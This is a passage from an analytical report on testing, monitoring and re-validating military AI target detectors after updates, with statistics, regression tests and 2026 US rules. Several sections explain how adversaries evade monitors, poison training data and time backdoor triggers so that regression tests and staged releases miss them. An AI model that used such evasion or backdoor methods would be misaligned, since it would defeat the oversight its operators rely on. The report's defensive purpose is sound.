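Here x(t) is the measurement on day t, such as the number of known vehicles that the detector missed. Its normal average is μ, and k is an allowance for small rises that the unit will ignore. Engineers often set k to half the rise they most want to catch. The sum S grows on days when misses exceed μ + k and shrinks on other days. Because S can't fall below zero, a long run of good results can't hide a later failure, as it could if the unit judged the detector by its overall record. The unit investigates when S reaches a chosen threshold, h.

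In a hypothetical example, analysts check 50 known vehicles a day and the detector normally misses four. The unit wants to catch a rise to eight, so k is 2, and it sets h at 8. The enemy changes its camouflage on day 5.

| Day | Misses in 50 | Misses − μ − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | +3 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | +2 | 5 |
| 7 | 9 | +3 | 8 |

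The sum reaches the threshold on the third day of the new camouflage. An alarm set to go off at ten misses in a single day would not have gone off. With these settings, chance should cause a false alarm only once in several years, and a lasting rise to eight misses should trigger the alarm after four or five days on average. A lower threshold would detect changes sooner but waste more of the analysts' time on false alarms.

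The example depends on somebody knowing how many vehicles the detector missed. On a test range, the engineers know because they parked the vehicles themselves. In war, the unit may learn of a missed vehicle weeks later or never. People can check a random sample of the pictures in which the detector found nothing, but if one such picture in 100 contains a vehicle, they have to look at about 5,000 to find 50. They may also overlook a well-hidden vehicle and wrongly confirm the detector's result.

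Engineers therefore often track something easier to measure, such as the brightness of the pictures, the number of detections or the model's confidence. All of these can stay normal while accuracy falls sharply. In the Air Force test described earlier, the program's confidence was still 90 per cent when it was right only about a quarter of the time, so a cumulative sum of falls in confidence would have stayed at zero.

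An opponent can also deliberately keep the numbers normal. Suppose a station usually marks 20 guns a day in one sector. The enemy hides half of them and sets out enough decoys to produce ten false marks. The station still marks 20 guns a day, so no one can tell from the count that half the marks are now wrong.

Opponents have less freedom when the unit knows the true outcomes. In the CUSUM example, an enemy who raised the number of missed vehicles from four to five a day would probably avoid triggering the alarm for months, but would hide only one more vehicle in 50. A force can create some known outcomes by regularly parking its own vehicles under copies of the enemy's latest netting where its drones will film them, though the quality of the results will depend on how closely the copies match the real netting.

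### How many successes are enough

After an update, someone has to decide how many trials to run. The simplest rule covers a test with no failures. If a system succeeds in a share R of trials, the chance that it succeeds in n independent trials in a row is Rⁿ. When that chance is no more than α, n straight successes are good evidence that the true rate is higher than R. Solving Rⁿ ≤ α for n gives

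n ≥ ln(α) / ln(R)

At 95 per cent confidence (α = 0.05), a unit needs 29 straight successes to support a claim of at least 90 per cent reliability, because 0.9²⁸ is 5.2 per cent, just above α, and 0.9²⁹ is 4.7 per cent, just below it. A claim of 95 per cent takes 59 straight successes, and 99 per cent takes 299. If one trial fails, the unit needs 46 trials in all for the 90 per cent claim and 93 for the 95 per cent claim.

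A system with a true reliability below 90 per cent would pass the 29-trial test less than 5 per cent of the time. The test's 95 per cent confidence level refers to this limit on the pass rate. The probability that a system which has passed is at least 90 per cent reliable can be different, because it also depends on how many of the systems tested are unreliable.

Requiring 29 successes in a row will often fail a good system. One that succeeds 95 per cent of the time has only a 23 per cent chance of passing. Its manager will be tempted to try again, but a pass after repeated attempts is weaker evidence of reliability. A system that is exactly 90 per cent reliable has a 4.7 per cent chance of passing one test but a 38 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten. A team that retrains its model every week could make ten attempts in ten weeks, so testers need a record of the failures as well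 as the pass.

An opponent who chooses the conditions causes a deeper problem. The rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will face. What it measures is an average over m conditions,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ

where rᵢ is the reliability in condition i and wᵢ is that condition's share of the trials. The testers set the shares in the test, and the enemy sets many of them in battle. An enemy who knows the system's weaknesses will put as much weight as possible on the condition with the lowest r.

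Suppose a detector always finds vehicles in the open and never finds those under one type of net. If 2 per cent of the test vehicles have the net, the detector is 98 per cent reliable and passes the 29-trial test more than half the time. The claim that it is at least 90 per cent reliable is true for the mix of vehicles in the test. If the enemy then puts the net on every vehicle, reliability falls to zero. A test with 299 vehicles would include about six under the net and would very probably expose the weakness, but only because somebody had already thought of the net. If the enemy invents the net after the test, no number of trials without it will reveal the weakness.

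Testers can make a stronger claim by running the test separately in each combination of conditions. Three kinds of weather, four kinds of camouflage and two heights make 24 combinations, so 29 straight successes in each would take 696 trials. That would support a reliability of 90 per cent in every combination, whatever mix of them the enemy chose, but it would not cover a fifth kind of camouflage. The force needs a red team to search for failures caused by methods that nobody has listed, and to record how much effort it took to find each failure.

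### Regression tests

A regression test reruns old cases after a change to check that the new version can still do what the previous one could. Suppose an old detector is right about 920 of 1,000 stored pictures and its replacement is right about 935. The replacement might have corrected 55 mistakes and made 40 new ones. If 12 of the new mistakes are ambulances labeled as military trucks, the unit should reject the update despite its better score. A useful test report therefore lists every picture on which the answer changed and sets separate limits for mistakes that could kill the wrong people.

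The Department of Defense directive similarly requires that any change made after a weapon's first operational test be tested enough to ensure that critical safety features have not deteriorated, with automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. Testers must also identify new operating states, which for a drone might include searching, tracking and attacking. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, officials may require a new operational test of the whole system.

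This approach suits planning software, whose states engineers can list, better than it suits a recognition model. Retraining the model may change which objects the drone treats as tanks without altering any state or transition, so a tester who checked only the states would miss the change.

Sofia and colleagues propose incremental certification to avoid repeating every test. Under this method, a change to one module reopens only the safety arguments that depend on it. Engineers need records linking each module to its requirements and test evidence so that they can trace what a change affects. But a change can also have effects that the records don't capture. A new recognition model may produce the same kind of output as the old one but give slightly higher scores or take half a second longer, and either difference could disrupt the tracking software that uses its results. The method is still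 a proposal, with a demonstration scheduled in the white paper for 2027–2029, and it comes from an interested party, since fortiss hopes to help build it.

A fleet with mixed equipment takes more work to re-validate. If it has three types of camera and two types of onboard computer, the same model runs in six configurations, and engineers should run the regression test on each.

Some teams now use AI tools to write their automated tests. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires reviewers to examine such tests about as rigorously as manually written code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction also requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. This is sensible because a tool that gets the software's requirements wrong could write both a faulty program and a test that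 the program passes.

A stored set of test cases becomes less useful as engineers adjust their models to it. Keeping part of the set hidden from developers slows this. Each successful enemy attack should also go into the set, although the Go experiments showed that a program can learn to defeat recorded attacks and then lose to a variation of one.

### Checking pictures from the field

Images from the front are the best material for retraining, but they are also the easiest for the enemy to influence. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA's 2025 guidance recommends quality controls and provenance checks for data.

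A cautious unit would keep new pictures out of the training set until someone had confirmed their labels with other evidence, such as a recovered wreck or a radar track. It would also limit how many pictures come from any one place. Capping the number makes more sense than capping the share, since Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of very different sizes. Nobody has shown what number would be safe for a detector.

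Engineers can then train two versions of the model, one with all the new pictures and one without those from one site, and list the test pictures on which the two disagree. If leaving out one depot changes the answers about one type of missile launcher everywhere, an analyst should look closely at what that depot displayed to the camera. Checking 20 sites this way would mean training 21 models, so a busy unit might check only the sites that supplied the most pictures.

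Regression tests also help here, but mainly against crude attacks. ExecutiveGov, citing the news site TechRepublic, reports that poisoning 3 per cent of the training data lowered accuracy by 11 per cent. Any reasonable regression test should reveal a fall of that size. But a model with a backdoor would pass both the regression test and the comparison of two versions unless the test pictures happened to contain the backdoor's trigger.

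### Rollback and fallback

To roll back to an earlier version of a model, a unit needs the old model file, its settings, software that can still run it, and a crew that has practised the change. Preparation also includes keeping records. The Pentagon's September instruction requires teams that write software with AI to record the models, versions and important datasets they used. With similar records for recognition models, a unit could tell which versions had been trained on a batch of pictures later found to be poisoned, and so how far back it had to go.

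Rolling back can undo a bad update, but it does not help against the new netting, because the old version already failed against it. It can also bring back a security hole that the update had closed. Old models are also worth keeping because an enemy whose new camouflage has been defeated may return to an earlier kind, which an older model may be better at recognising.

A fallback mode is a way of operating with only part of the system. Sofia and colleagues explain that classical safety engineering calls for stopping a machine when conditions go beyond those it was validated for. They argue that armed forces will often prefer to continue in a degraded state, because doing nothing can itself cause a mission to fail. In a crewed aircraft, stopping a critical function could be catastrophic.

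How far this argument applies depends on the task. A reconnaissance detector that finds only half the vehicles is still useful if the commander knows this, but a weapon that wrongly marks ambulances as targets is worse than no weapon. Directive 3000.09 is stricter about attacks, requiring a weapon to end an attack or request operator input if it cannot complete the attack within the time and place its commander intended. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot request input, so it must end such an attack.

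Sofia and colleagues also want systems to adjust how much risk they accept during a mission, which an opponent could exploit. If a weapon responded to jamming by attacking at a lower confidence score, the enemy could use jamming to control when and where that lower threshold applied. A safer fallback would restrict what the weapon may do, for example by allowing it to track a vehicle but not strike it.

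### What the rules require after a change

The Department of Defense directive also requires the armed service that owns a weapon to monitor it between updates for changes in its design or environment that call for more testing. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must check that this monitoring exists and that testers have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Tests must be realistic enough to give confidence in the weapon's performance against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

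The directive does not specify how many trials this takes or set a deadline, and uses words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient". A single number would hardly suit both a small drone and a ship's defensive gun, but one program could run 29 trials and another 696, and both could claim to comply.

The directive's scope also has gaps. It excludes unarmed platforms, so a reconnaissance drone's detector falls outside it, as do the decision-support systems discussed earlier. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected need no senior review, though the testing rules still apply. Ukraine's drones with a lock-on switch would probably fall into this group. In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

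The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be tested for security and reliability, according to a summary on Mondaq. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written after the memorandum, describes the update as pending and expresses hope that it will tighten the definitions. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version since. Annual reviews would suit a fast-changing threat better than the decade-long gap between the 2012 and 2023 versions.

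Other orders from 2026 call for fewer repeated checks. In a memo of 28 September on defences against drones, Hegseth barred the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that approvers must reuse other organisations' test results for commanders facing the same threat, and that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues. The Pentagon issued a "corrected copy" of the guidance in November, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

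Reusing test results can save trials if the conditions are the same. A test against one type of drone in the desert is weak evidence of how a system would perform against another type over a forest. It is also unclear whether "material change" includes a change by the enemy. A safety review mainly assesses whether a weapon endangers people it should not, which is a narrower question than whether it still works. But new enemy drones that resemble friendly aircraft could make an unaltered system unsafe. A time-limited approval would partly address this, because someone would have to review the system again when the approval expired.

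| US rule | Covers | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Retest safety features; new senior review if a modified autonomous weapon falls outside the earlier approval |
| Responsible AI memo (2021) | The Pentagon's AI projects generally | Encourages monitoring and verification, but is not a formal instruction |
| Counter-drone memo (2026) | Defences against drones | No repeated safety review without a material change that creates new risk |
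| Software instruction (2026) | Software written with AI tools | Review the code and tests; a person approves safety-critical changes |

Sofia and colleagues cite NATO's revised 2024 AI strategy as part of a shift towards treating trustworthiness, transparency and human oversight as basic engineering requirements. These aims are compatible with the US directive, but they do not specify which tests an engineer should repeat after retraining a detector. The white paper argues that existing safety certification has the same weakness because it was designed for software that behaves predictably.

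### Who has the time and staff to test

Rules on monitoring do little if projects do not plan for it. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.

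Some of these projects were at an early stage, and an official who doesn't know about monitoring may have a colleague who does. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so GAO's ten are a small sample. Even if GAO had picked them at random, the share of officials who don't know could be from about 7 to 65 per cent. Still, if a force waits until after deployment to arrange monitoring, its contract may not give it access to the data it needs.

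The Pentagon's Responsible AI division, which helps teach project teams about the guidelines, received authority in 2023 to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and GAO considered it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage but had not acted on it by 22 October.

A separate review, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), examined test policy for weapons in general. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices missing from that policy included early involvement of testers, iterative testing and digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a particular system. GAO called the test organisations' present role reactive. Weapon programs told its auditors that problems discovered in testing contributed to delays. Tests usually find faults that are already there, so finding them earlier would save time, while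 abolishing the tests would leave the faults to be discovered in combat.

Militaries also need the right to test the systems they buy. Pentagon officials told GAO, for its review of federal AI purchases, that their policies did not require them to collect lessons learned, which could include useful contract terms on data rights and testing. A military that forgets to buy these rights for one detector may therefore repeat the mistake with the next.

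Responsibility for testing autonomous systems is moving. Hegseth created Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies one office for development and developmental testing, and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests, but the final law may not include that provision. Testers who work beside operators should learn quickly what has changed at the front, but they may find it harder to fail a system that their own organisation is under pressure to deploy.

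The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promised in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems they expand and which they cut. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes that the letter gives no start date for operational testing. Combat's great advantage as a test is that a real enemy chooses the conditions, but its records are poor. A lost drone may leave no evidence of whether a jammer, a decoy or a loose wire caused its failure, and good results may show only that the enemy has not adapted yet.

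### Whether continuous testing is worth the delay

Thorough testing can delay an update until it is no longer useful. If a range can run 60 field trials a week, the 696 trials in the earlier example would take nearly 12 weeks. By the delay model in the section on strategic surprise, an opponent who changes its methods every eight weeks would make the update obsolete before it reached anyone.

A force can divide the work instead. An automated regression test on stored pictures might run overnight after every change. Fifty-nine field trials against the new camouflage would take about a week at the same range. Testers could then continue through the full set of combinations while the force restricted the system's use in conditions they had not reached. The force would accept some risk in the meantime, but it would know which conditions carried that risk.

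There is little direct evidence that continuous testing makes military AI more resilient. GAO bases its case for iterative testing on leading companies that bring complex products to market efficiently, but their customers, unlike a military adversary, are not trying to make the products fail. Sofia and colleagues rely on methods from the car, energy and space industries and acknowledge that armed forces still have to validate these methods in contested conditions. The published figures from the Navy's mine-hunting project, described earlier, measure only the speed of its updates.

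Automated regression tests take little effort once somebody has collected the pictures, and they catch a type of fault that retraining is known to cause. Monitoring known vehicles also takes little effort compared with the harm of losing a battle to an undetected change. The case for repeating large field trials after every update is weak, because they are certain to cause delay and the extra safety depends on testers correctly guessing the enemy's next move. A useful experiment would assign similar units to monthly or yearly retests and introduce the same new camouflage, unannounced, into both groups' exercises. The organisers could then compare how soon each group noticed the change and how many vehicles it missed before then.

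Releasing an update to a few units first can replace some of the field trials. Suppose two platoons fly 40 missions with the new version. They have a 99 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 10 per cent of missions, but only a 33 per cent chance of seeing one that occurs in 1 per cent. The missions may not reveal a backdoor at all, because an attacker who knows how the force releases its updates can wait until every unit has the new version before presenting the trigger.
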